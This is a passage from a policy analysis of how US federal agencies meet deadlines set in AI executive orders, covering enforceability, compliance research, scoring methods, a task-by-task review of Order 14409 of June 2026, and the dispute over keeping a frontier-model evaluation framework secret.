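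How to rank "submit" and "establish" is debatable. A press release often announces a new body, while a report to the president can stay private. But a report either reached the president or didn't, whereas people can disagree about whether a body with a name but no staff exists. "Issue" and "release" are close to "publish", but agencies can issue guidance internally.

A deadline adds little to an instruction to "prioritize" something. Order 14409 gave the Secretary of War 30 days to prioritize cyber defense, and gave the Committee on National Security Systems the same task and deadline for the government's national security systems. Neither had to write anything, so officials who already treated cyber defense as a priority could say they had complied on the first day. The instruction may still help a security team argue for staff or money.

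Biden gave one 30-day task especially weak wording. The Technology Modernization Board, which oversees a fund for upgrading government technology, had to "consider" prioritizing money for AI projects, and only "as it deems appropriate". In another provision, he required the housing secretary to issue guidance on tenant screening within 180 days but merely "encouraged" the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to do the same, so the deadline bound only the housing secretary.

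Qualifying phrases can also weaken strong verbs. Order 14179 gave OMB's director 60 days to revise two memoranda "as necessary", which left him to judge how much needed changing. Under the Genesis Mission order, the Energy Secretary only has to "seek to" demonstrate the platform, so a failed attempt could still meet the requirement.

### Counting to a Saturday

The due date for the 60-day tasks in Order 14409 depends on how the days are counted. Trump signed the order on Tuesday 2 June 2026. Under the usual method, the day of signing doesn't count, so day 1 is 3 June and day 60 is Saturday 1 August, the date the Congressional Research Service also used. Counting the day of signing as day 1 would give Friday 31 July. Counting from publication on 5 June would give Tuesday 4 August, but the order's deadlines run from its own date.

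It is less clear whether officials then have until Monday 3 August. Federal courts would extend their own deadlines this way. Their rule, in the U.S. Code's *Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers*, excludes the day of the triggering event, counts intervening weekends, and moves a final day that falls on a weekend or legal holiday to the next working day. It applies to court rules, court orders and statutes that have no counting method of their own, but it does not list executive orders. The appeals courts' version, in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 26. Computing And Extending Time*, has the same scope.

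For documents published in the Federal Register, the day after publication is day 1, and a final day on a weekend or holiday moves to the next federal business day (section 18.17 in the eCFR's *Preparation and Transmittal of Documents Generally*). The 90th day for a document published on 1 October 2007 was Sunday 30 December, so the Federal Register's table gives 31 December. This method applies to periods that run from publication, but deadlines in AI directives generally run from signing.

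The closest precedent involving a president is from 1890. An 1870 law to shrink the army required the president to discharge surplus officers who remained after 1 January 1871. That day was a Sunday, and the War Department issued its order on 2 January. Lieutenant Harlow Street, whom the order removed, sued for 16 years' salary, arguing that it came too late to put him on the surplus list. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Street v. United States* (U.S. Reports), finding that "the matter of time was not vital" to the law's purpose. It added that a power which lasts through a given day can generally be used the next day if the given day is a Sunday. Later courts have cited the case for that principle (excerpts in vLex, *Street v. United States*).

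*Street* concerned a power under a statute, and the court addressed only Sundays. Neither the case nor the two written rules settle the matter for executive orders, but together they make Monday 3 August the more reasonable deadline. A court is unlikely to settle it either, because these directives state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

Deadlines fall on weekends often enough to affect a count of how many were met. All seven of the 120-day deadlines in NSPM-11 fell on Saturday 3 October 2026, and the Genesis Mission's 90-day deadline fell on a Sunday. Scorers should list the calendar date but accept delivery on the following Monday as on time.

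## What makes an agency meet a date, and how other federal deadlines fare

Courts almost never enforce deadlines in executive orders, because presidents word the orders to prevent such lawsuits and judges apply that wording. The White House, OMB, Congress and reporters can still put pressure on officials to deliver on time, but the pressure varies greatly from task to task. Outside AI policy, researchers and auditors have found that agencies often miss their deadlines, even those Congress set by law.

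### What the closing clauses do

Most executive orders end with the same few provisions, which appear in section 5 of the Federal Register text of Order 14409. Under the most important one, the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". If Treasury opened its cybersecurity clearinghouse late, a bank could not use the order to sue.

The other clauses give officials lawful reasons to be late. Because the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", an agency with no money for a task can miss the deadline without disobeying the president. The order must also be carried out "consistent with applicable law", so if a statute requires public comment before a rule takes effect, the agency has to collect the comments even if that takes longer than the order allows. Another clause preserves OMB's role in budgetary, administrative and legislative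 proposals. A report that asks for money or proposes a bill may therefore have to wait for OMB, and the order doesn't extend the deadline to allow for that.

Courts have enforced the no-rights clause even against people with a strong personal stake. In *Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), a former official, Mark Moyar, wanted the records behind decisions about his security clearance. A 1995 executive order requires agencies to give such records to people they find ineligible, but the appeals court held that Moyar could not enforce the order. It cited its own earlier ruling that neither the Constitution nor the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute on how agencies make decisions, treats such an order as "law". The court did not publish *Moyar* as a precedent, but it relied on published rulings from 1993 and 2023.

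The court did send Moyar's case back, because the trial judge had not properly considered whether an agency's own rules could support a claim. The Defense Department's manual, for example, gives people in his position a "right" to request records. By the same logic, an agency that copied a president's deadline into a binding regulation might make it enforceable, but agencies have little reason to do this for a one-time report.

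When courts decline to enforce an executive order, enforcement is left to the president, as an older labor dispute shows. President Clinton had ordered agencies to bargain with unions over certain subjects, and some refused. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles such complaints, said it had no power to enforce executive orders. An appeals court agreed and cited the no-rights clause, according to Government Executive's *Court rules managers can't be legally forced to bargain* (1999). The president of the National Treasury Employees Union then urged Clinton to enforce his own order.

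### When a court can enforce a date

Section 706(1) of the APA lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on its limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to protect federal land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The justices ruled unanimously that such a suit can proceed only if the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law required. A general duty to protect land was too broad, because a judge enforcing it would end up supervising the bureau's daily work.

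The court gave a telecommunications deadline as an example of a duty that judges can enforce. In 1996 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write regulations on connecting telephone networks. If the commission had missed that date, a court could have ordered it to issue the regulations promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

Most tasks in AI orders fail at least one part of the *Norton* test. Order 14409's instruction to "prioritize" cyber defense does not call for a discrete action. The instruction to release cybersecurity directives within 30 days comes closer, since a directive is a specific document, but only the president set that deadline. If Congress put the same deadline in a statute, the task might pass the test.

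Even then, a judge might not order the agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains that federal appeals courts disagree about whether they must do so when an agency misses a statutory deadline. In a 1999 case about the habitat of an endangered minnow, the Tenth Circuit held that they must, because section 706(1) uses the word "shall". The D.C. Circuit instead weighs factors such as the length of the delay, any timetable from Congress, the risk to health and the agency's other priorities. In 1991 it declined to order the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act faster for a maker of generic drugs, even though the agency had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for deciding applications. The FDA was behind on all such applications, so an order would only have moved one company to the front of the line. Sylvester (2024), in a law review note, urges courts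 to take missed statutory deadlines more seriously out of respect for Congress.

Where Congress has set no deadline, courts tend to find a delay unreasonable only after two or three years. Biden's 2023 AI order was in force for less than fifteen months. Even if judges applied the same test to presidential deadlines, many orders could no longer be in force by the time a delay seemed unreasonable. When Congress has set a deadline, an agency can still be years late before a judge acts. In a case described in *Self-imposed agency deadlines*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was six years late with regulations when a federal court called the delay "egregious" and set new dates.

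A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff harmed by the delay. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, notes that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed statutory deadline, yet courts have mostly prevented legislators from suing over one. If the Defense Department's AI steering committee is late with the findings due to Congress in January 2027, it is not obvious who could sue. Suing the president for failing to enforce his own order looks even less promising, because the APA does not apply to presidents, as *Reviewing presidential orders* notes.

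Congress can enforce a deadline without lawsuits by attaching a penalty to it, known as a hammer provision. A 1990 law on nutrition labels gave the FDA 24 months to write final rules. If it missed the deadline, its proposed rules would automatically become binding. The FDA habitually missed deadlines but substantially met this one. Order 14409 sets no automatic consequence for an official who misses one of its dates.

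### The pressures that remain

The president can demand that officials obey an order and can fire many of those who don't, but he cannot check dozens of dates himself. Whether anyone checks them for him depends on how the White House organizes the work. The best-documented example is Executive Order 14028, Biden's May 2021 order on cybersecurity. GAO's audit, *Cybersecurity* (2024), found that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, took over tracking the order in March 2022, only two months before the last of its dated actions was due. The office reviewed what agencies had done and looked for ways to close the gaps.

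OMB has more direct tools. For the cybersecurity order, it confirmed that 70 agencies had submitted plans for "zero trust" security, which means continuing to check users and devices after they have joined a network. OMB and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, held sessions with agencies to advance the plans. OMB also issued a memorandum setting specific standards in January 2022 and another in July 2022 on what to prioritize in the next budget. Because OMB reviews agencies' funding requests, an agency that ignored this work would have had to explain itself to the same office that reviews its budget.

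No other office has the same leverage over OMB. GAO found five requirements of the cybersecurity order only partly complete. OMB was responsible for three of them, all concerning money or resources for carrying out the order. One was a cost analysis. OMB's staff said they had covered the subject in regular conversations with agencies, but they could not show GAO an analysis. In November 2024, GAO was still waiting for documentation on all three. AI orders rely heavily on OMB, so its deadlines may be among the harder ones to enforce.

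GAO's main power is to investigate and publish its findings. Its auditors can ask for documents, interview officials and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to make them. Reporting that a task is unfinished sometimes helps get it done. The April 2024 audit found that CISA had not issued a required list of critical software, and by November GAO had verified that agencies had access to a list of examples and guidance on using it. But audits are slow. GAO started this one in October 2022 and published it almost two years after the order's last deadline.

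Members of Congress can write letters, call officials to hearings and withhold money. In a 1988 transportation spending law, Congress withheld part of certain offices' budgets until their agency issued a final rule. These tools don't require an enforceable right, so Congress can use them on a president's deadlines as well as its own, though it has less reason to use them on a president's. Atherley notes that legislators gain little from monitoring agencies even when the deadline is in a statute.

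Press coverage can quickly embarrass an agency if reporters can count the deadlines it has missed. In July 2006 GAO reported that EPA had met only a handful of its deadlines on toxic air pollution, and Government Executive, a news outlet for federal managers, ran the story under a headline calling the program inadequate. Reporters can rarely track private reports to the president this way, so officials who are late with one may face questions only from the White House.

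All this pressure can end when a new president takes office. The new president can revoke an earlier order, as the Congressional Research Service's primer on executive orders notes, and any unfinished tasks then lapse, as they did under Order 14110. But a rule or guidance document that an agency has already issued under its own powers generally stays in effect until the agency withdraws it, and a deadline that Congress set survives because the president cannot repeal a statute. A sitting president can also release officials from a deadline without revoking the order, by no longer asking about it.

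### Whether agencies do what presidents order

Political scientists have mostly studied whether agencies carry out executive orders at all, rather than whether they do so on time. The best-known numbers come from Joshua Kennedy's article *“Do This! Do That!” and Nothing Will Happen* (2015), which followed orders across ten agencies. As Kennedy explains in *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), he used data from 1989 to 2011 and counted an agency as responding if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its legal authority.

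| What the order contained | Estimated chance that a rule followed |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline for any order | Just under 2.5% |
| Named the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asked for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Named the agency and asked for a rule | Just over 67% |

Kennedy notes that many orders, such as those that only create an advisory committee, don't call for a rule, so his 2.5% baseline shouldn't be read as a compliance rate. AI orders mostly ask for reports, plans and guidance, so an agency could deliver everything on time and still count as unresponsive by his measure. The 67% figure is more informative because it covers cases where the president asked a named agency for a rule. About a third of those requests produced none.

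Kennedy also found that agencies responded less often when their heads disagreed with the president's politics, but the politics of the agency as a whole made no significant difference. Agencies with a larger share of political appointees were less responsive too. He suggests that presidents who choose appointees for loyalty may get weaker managers, but he did not measure competence and calls this explanation speculative.

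Andrew Rudalevige found in *By Executive Order* (2021) that agencies outside the president's own office wrote 44 to 49 percent of executive orders almost entirely by themselves, according to a Cato Institute review. An agency that writes its own instructions can choose tasks it already plans to do and dates it expects to meet. If those orders also tend to be the most specific, specific instructions might seem to work better because the agencies were already willing to carry them out.

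*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) tests part of this explanation on 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. The study again measured response by whether the agency issued a final rule, and it accounted for how much the agency had helped write the order. Specific instructions and the agency's capacity to do the work both predicted a response, while helping to write the order had little effect by itself. That makes it less likely that specificity is only a sign of an agency writing its own assignment. However, agencies with more structural protection from presidential control responded less to orders that the White House wrote without them.

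Based on these findings, a drafter of AI orders would do well to name the agency, describe the product and check that the agency has people who can produce it. The findings can't be used to predict an on-time rate, the share of tasks already due that officials delivered by the deadline, because both studies measured completion, and only of one kind of product.

### How often agencies meet other deadlines

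GAO's audit of the cybersecurity order is the closest comparison for AI, because the order gave dated tasks to many of the same offices, including OMB and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. GAO judged 49 of 55 requirements (89%) fully complete and five partly complete, and one no longer applied. But GAO recorded their status as of March 2024, and every dated action had been due by May 2022, so a task finished 20 months late would count the same as one finished early. GAO also left out provisions that did not involve government-wide leadership or oversight, so the audit doesn't show how well individual agencies secured their own systems.

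An agency can complete most of its required actions and still miss most of its deadlines, as EPA did under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) found that EPA had completed 404 of 452 required actions by April 2005, which is also 89%. But EPA had missed the deadline for 256 of the 338 actions with statutory deadlines before that month, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service cites, so at most 24% were on time. EPA had far longer to catch up than the agencies under the cybersecurity order did, so those agencies weren't necessarily as late.

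EPA did even worse on the part of the same law that covers toxic air pollution. It had met 12 requirements on time and 202 late, 89 were overdue, and 150 were not yet due, according to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006). Of the requirements already due, EPA had completed 71%, but only 4% on time. GAO found that EPA finished its emissions standards for large industrial sources about four years late.

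Studies of many agencies give higher on-time rates for statutory deadlines, though still below half. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that agencies met 27% of their deadlines between 1988 and 2003. Atherley examined 2,684 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies met 47.4%. Both studies relied on the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned and recent rules. The different years probably account for some of the gap, since Atherley estimated from limited data that agencies met fewer than 21% of deadlines before 1995. He also made generous choices, accepting many kinds of action as equivalent to a final rule and, when an entry gave only a month, dating the action to the 1st and the deadline to the 15th.

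Agencies did much better with deadlines that came out of lawsuits. Atherley counted just under 600 of these, and agencies met nearly 80%. The difference is partly because more than 500 of them fell on EPA and the Interior Department, which were also better than most at meeting statutory deadlines. But EPA itself met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines and almost 90% of those from lawsuits, a gap of about 25 points that is smaller than the one across all agencies but still large. Likely reasons are that agencies fear a judge and that they sometimes negotiate these dates in a settlement, which gives them a chance to reject impossible ones.

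| Tasks counted | Completed at any time | Completed on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 cybersecurity order, 55 requirements | 89% | GAO did not report a rate |
| 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, status in April 2005 | 89% of 452 | At most 24% of 338 already due |
| Toxic air pollution program, 303 requirements due by 2006 | 71% | 4% |
| Statutory rulemaking deadlines, 1988–2003 (Gersen and O'Connell) | Not part of the rate | 27% |
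| Statutory rulemaking deadlines, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | Not part of the rate | 47% |
| Judicial deadlines, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | Not part of the rate | Nearly 80% |

Neither statutory rate is a good forecast for an AI order. Writing a federal rule takes 511 days on average, according to Gersen and O'Connell, and usually requires public comment. A report or an internal memorandum is much easier to produce, so agencies should meet more of those deadlines. But courts don't enforce a president's deadlines, and AI orders often allow 180 days or less. Agencies are unlikely to meet nearly all of these deadlines, since they miss more than half of those that Congress writes into law.

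Workload matters too. Atherley found that agencies met more than 70% of the 188 deadlines that fell in 2000 but less than 35% of the 180 that fell in 2011, when many came from new laws on health insurance and financial regulation. The number of deadlines was nearly the same, so the difficulty of the work or the agencies' capacity to do it must have changed. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treats lateness as a choice managers make when politics and staff limit what they can finish. An AI order that gives one office many tasks due on the same day forces its managers to choose which tasks to delay.

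### Speed against quality

Deadlines seem to speed agencies up, even though agencies miss many of them. Gersen and O'Connell found that a statutory deadline shortens a rulemaking by around 100 days on average, about a fifth of its usual length. A president might therefore set shorter deadlines in the hope of getting work a little sooner, but Gersen and O'Connell call the effect modest and warn that it can reduce quality.

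Deadlines can reduce public input. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under deadlines are more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the usual comment process. Deadlines can also delay work that has no deadline, because staff who hurry to finish one task have to put something else aside. A case study of the FDA's food-labeling rules, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, found that the threat of automatic rules got the FDA to act, but that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Atherley cites further research linking deadlines to weaker economic analysis of new rules.

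Work without a deadline may not get done at all. In 1993 a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. OSHA started on a rule but made little progress for nearly a decade. After losing a lawsuit in 2002, it agreed to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by February 2006, and it met both dates. Taking more years to improve the analysis would hardly have left workers better off. But the timetable gave OSHA more than three years, so the case supports firm deadlines, not short ones.

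Defenders of short deadlines in executive orders can also argue that a report is easier to fix than a rule. A rushed rule may impose costs on companies until the agency changes it, which can take years, while a president who gets a rushed report with gaps can ask for another. Delay also does harm when the subject is changing quickly, since a careful survey of AI models may be out of date by the time it is finished.

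This reply works well for tasks such as listing existing grant programs or naming members of a task force, where extra months would add little. It is weaker when other officials will build on the result. Order 14409, for example, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified testing process, which the head of the National Security Agency is to use to decide which models the government should examine before release. A flawed test could miss a dangerous model or waste effort on a harmless one. The order also directs agencies to "maintain" the process, so they can improve a rough first version, but it sets no deadline for improvements.

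None of these studies compared the quality of presidential reports written under short and long deadlines, so the size of the tradeoff between speed and quality for AI orders is unknown. A president who wants both could ask for a first version in 60 days and a revised one in 180. The second deadline would give officials a reason to return to the work when the White House has probably turned to other matters.

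## How to tell whether a deadline was met

Before looking at the evidence, anyone who computes an on-time rate has to decide how to count tasks that officials finish without publishing anything, tasks they only half finish, and tasks that lose their legal basis when a new president revokes the order. For Order 14409 of June 2026, the rate can be 13% or 100%, depending on how the scorer counts such cases.

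### Six outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| On time | Dated evidence shows that the complete deliverable existed by the due date |
| Late | Officials completed the deliverable after the due date |
| Partly done | Officials delivered some of what the task called for |
| Reported done but unpublished | An official says the task is complete, but outsiders cannot see the result |
| Unknown | Nothing shows whether officials did the task |
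| Cancelled | The president or Congress ended the task before it came due |

A scorer should mark a task "unknown" only after looking for a published report and finding none, and "not checked" if nobody has looked. Published reports are usually easy to find, so a failed search is some evidence that none was published. A "cancelled" task stays in the count if the president revoked the order after the deadline, because the unfinished task was already late.

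Suppose an order has 20 dated requirements. Officials deliver eight on time, three late and one in part. They say they finished three more but publish nothing. The outcome of another three is unknown, and a new president cancels the last two before they come due.

| How the scorer treats the doubtful cases | Calculation | On-time rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts all 20 and accepts only dated public evidence | 8 of 20 | 40% |
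| Leaves out the cancelled tasks | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Also leaves out the unknown tasks | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Also accepts officials' word on the unpublished tasks | 11 of 15 | 73% |

The on-time rate covers only tasks already due, so leaving out cancelled tasks fits its definition. Doing so can still inflate the rate for an order that a president revoked early, because drafters tend to give easy tasks short deadlines, and the hard ones are cancelled before they are due. The effect is small when only a few tasks are cancelled. For the 2021 cybersecurity order, GAO counted one requirement that no longer applied, and leaving it out would have raised the completion rate from 89% to 91%.

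Leaving out the unknown tasks is harder to defend, because it assumes that officials did as well on them as on the rest. They may have done worse, since an agency has more reason to announce a deadline it met than one it missed, or better, since many of the tasks that officials can do in private are easy. It is therefore safer to give a range. If the scorer accepts officials' word on the unpublished tasks, the imaginary order's rate ranges from 61% if every unknown task was missed to 78% if every one was on time.

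### Three ways to look for evidence

The easiest method is to search public documents, as Stanford researchers did for the 2019 and 2020 AI orders. Others can repeat the search, and published documents are usually dated. But the method works badly for tasks that officials can finish in private, such as OMB's review of grant programs, because a search may find nothing whether officials met the deadline or ignored it. A public search therefore shows only the minimum that officials delivered.

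An auditor can ask for internal records, which is how GAO learned that OMB could not produce its cost analysis for the cybersecurity order. Someone without access to OMB's files would have had to take the staff's word or record the task as unknown. But audits are slow, and GAO's recorded only whether agencies finished their tasks, so it can't be used to calculate an on-time rate.

Outsiders can try to get the same records through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) sent four agencies requests about Order 14409, seeking the text of the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, its terms of participation and its legal authority. The group asked for expedited processing, saying the records' value was "measured in weeks". Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections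 that the government said the new cybersecurity clearinghouse needed.

Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the records within 20 business days. It sued on 1 September, a few days before that period ended (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In a motion filed with the suit, it argued that the agencies had not substantively responded. So a records request can be quicker than a GAO audit, but it may still take a lawsuit to get an answer.

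Accepting White House statements is the fastest method, and for classified work a statement may be all the public ever gets. But officials are then judging their own work, and news coverage can make one claim look like several. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The same day, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) attributed the claim to the White House in the headline but stated in the summary that the framework was finished on time. By 9 September, Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported as fact that the administration had met its deadline. All three reports probably rely on the same official's claim, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations.

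### Order 14409, task by task

The Federal Register text of the order contains eight dated requirements, all in sections 2 and 3. In the table, "not checked" means that nobody searched for evidence on that task for this tally, not that officials missed the date.

| Section | Task | Due in 2026 | Evidence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems prioritizes the cyber defense of national security systems | 2 July | Not checked | Unknown |
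| 2(b) | Secretary of War prioritizes the cyber defense of his department's systems | 2 July | Not checked | Unknown |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, releases cybersecurity directives and other guidance | 2 July | CISA issued a directive on 10 June | On time |
| 2(d) | Treasury Secretary forms an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July | White House announced it on 14 July as already working | Done, but possibly up to 12 days late |
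| 2(e) | OMB's director determines whether grant programs have money for AI tools that detect software flaws | 2 July | Not checked | Unknown |
| 2(f) | OPM's director expands hiring pathways for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | Not checked | Unknown |
| 3(a) | Treasury, War and Homeland Security develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 1 August | The official's statement of 3 August covered only the framework | Unknown |
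| 3(b) | The same three departments design a voluntary framework with AI developers | 1 August | Official said it was complete by the deadline | Reported done but unpublished |

The clearest success is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued 22 days early. It requires civilian agencies to repair high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them put off less dangerous ones. CISA's notice doesn't mention Order 14409, but there is good reason to connect the directive to it. Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference on 4 June that a directive implementing the order would come out by the end of that week. CISA issued Directive 26-04 the following Wednesday.

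The directive updates two older ones, and CISA issued it eight days after Trump signed the order. CISA's staff had probably started work before the signing, so the 30-day deadline may have done little to speed them up.

"On time" seems the fairer entry for CISA, although someone could also argue that it did only part of the job. Section 2(c) lists three aims: protecting civilian federal systems, expanding AI-enabled defensive tools, and helping state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools. The directive mainly serves the first. It applies to civilian agencies' information systems and not to federal contractors, as the law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out. But the order calls for directives and guidance "as appropriate", which gives CISA some choice.

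Treasury had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced it under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 July and identifies the program as the clearinghouse that section 2(d) called for. According to the White House, Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" software flaws, so it existed in some form before 14 July. But the announcement doesn't give the date it was formed, name the companies taking part, or identify the agency that runs it day to day.

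There is no public evidence that Treasury had formed the clearinghouse by 2 July. On 9 July the Congressional Research Service listed it among the order's tasks and raised questions about its funding, but did not say that it had been formed. This is weak evidence that Treasury was late, because Treasury could have set it up without the analysts knowing. A dated agreement with the partners, or a record of the first flaw reported to Gold Eagle, would largely settle whether Treasury met the deadline.

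Whether Gold Eagle works is a separate question from whether the deadline was met. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first.

The deadline for the voluntary framework fell on Saturday 1 August. The White House claimed on Monday 3 August that the framework was finalized. That was the last day allowed under the rule federal courts use, which moves a weekend deadline to the next business day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also cites a White House official who confirmed the claim but gave no details of the framework's contents.

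The best outside evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, and White House staff went over the text with a larger group on Tuesday 4 August. Reports of that meeting differ on whether the text was final. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) called the framework "recently completed". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the companies had reviewed the "current draft" and that it was unclear whether officials were still working on it.

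A fairly complete text must have existed by 4 August, because several people briefed on the meetings described it to reporters. Officials only had to "design" a framework under the order, so a text that still needed small changes might have been enough. The claim that officials finished on time is therefore plausible, but the only evidence for the exact date is their own statement.

Outsiders can't check whether the framework covers everything the order called for. Under the order, developers were to be able to find out whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access for up to 30 days under agreed protections, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework's text restricts which employees can use a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. It defines covered models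 as closed-source systems with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, when it was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Searches for later news found no release. The order doesn't require publication, so the White House has not missed a deadline by keeping the text private.

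**The benchmarking process.** The framework's vague definitions leave two possibilities for section 3(a). The NSA's director, who decides the threshold, may not have set one by 1 August, or he may have set one and the White House left the classified number out of the unclassified text. Someone without a security clearance cannot tell which.

### One record, two rates

Under a strict rule, a task counts as on time only if dated public evidence shows it was finished by the deadline. Only the cyber directive meets this standard, so the on-time rate is one out of all eight tasks, or 13%.

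Under a generous rule, the scorer accepts officials' word, counts a finished task as on time if its completion date is unclear, and leaves out tasks with no evidence. The directive, the clearinghouse and the framework all count as on time, and the other five tasks are left out, so the rate is three out of three, or 100%.

Neither change alone produces the whole gap. Accepting the clearinghouse and the framework but keeping all eight tasks gives 38%. Dropping the five unknown tasks but still requiring public evidence gives 33%.

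The strict rate is a minimum. It would rise to five in eight, or 63%, if evidence showed that officials did all four unchecked tasks on time. A public search is unlikely to find that evidence, because only the hiring expansion is likely to leave a clear public record. Two of the other tasks are to "prioritize" something, and the third is for OMB's director to reach a conclusion. Checking those three would probably require an audit.

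The generous rate is the worse summary because it makes the record look perfect based on three tasks, two of them doubtful. For an order this short, it is better to publish the outcome of each task than a single percentage.

### Secrecy and the case for publishing

The government has a stronger case for hiding the tests than for hiding the framework. Trump's order requires a classified benchmarking process, and the threshold for covered models is also classified. The order doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that published tests would help a developer keep a model just under the threshold, or show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials had similar fears about misuse in June, when the White House curbed the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. The unit had shared information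 about models' capabilities with the public.

The order also provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection when developers hand over an unreleased model. Some developers might not volunteer without these protections.

These reasons don't obviously apply to the general procedure. The order doesn't classify the framework, and the White House official who spoke to Axios didn't claim it was classified. The official said only that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

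Critics mostly accept that some parts of the framework should stay secret. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, conceded that the government might have good reason to withhold portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued mainly that the government should be accountable, because it would see powerful models before the public did and might gain the power to restrict them. They also said Congress needed the text while writing its own AI legislation.

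Five U.S. senators (2026) had made a more commercial argument on 3 August. They cited a June order from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the department did not fully lift the restrictions until 30 June. The senators warned that customers who can't predict such decisions may turn to Chinese models. They asked the government to explain its standards, its legal authority and how companies can appeal, in an unclassified document with a classified annex if necessary.

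Publishing the framework would let companies see whether its voluntary procedure made a sudden cutoff less likely, though it would not stop the government from using other powers. The June episode is an imperfect argument for publication, because the department used export controls and the framework did not yet exist.

Secrecy may also favor large companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered. The 28 groups feared that sharing it only with the largest developers would entrench those developers. The harm may be smaller than the groups feared, because Axios's sources said the framework excludes open models and appears likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. But those companies have only the word of unnamed sources that they are probably exempt, and they can't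 tell whether they would still be exempt if their next model were much better.

Classified tests can have outside reviewers too. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Such a center could also publicly confirm that the benchmarking process exists and say when officials finished it, without disclosing the tests.

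## How the deadlines of the 2019 and 2020 AI orders were met

The record on AI deadlines starts with two orders Trump signed in his first term, Order 13859 of February 2019 and Order 13960 of December 2020. Congress added more deadlines in the AI in Government Act, which became law later that month. Officials delivered one of the main documents about on time and others more than a year late. Auditors were still waiting for some of the work in 2025.

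### What officials had to deliver

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) has nine tasks with deadlines counted from the day of signing, 11 February 2019.

| Due in 2019 | Task | Would outsiders see the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May (90 days) | OMB asks the public which federal data and models need better access or quality | Yes, in the Federal Register |
| 12 May | OMB investigates what keeps researchers from using them | Not necessarily |
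| 12 May | Select Committee sends another White House committee recommendations on AI education and jobs | Not necessarily |
| 11 June (120 days) | OMB updates its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | Probably |
| 11 June | President receives a plan to protect the US advantage in AI | No, if classified |
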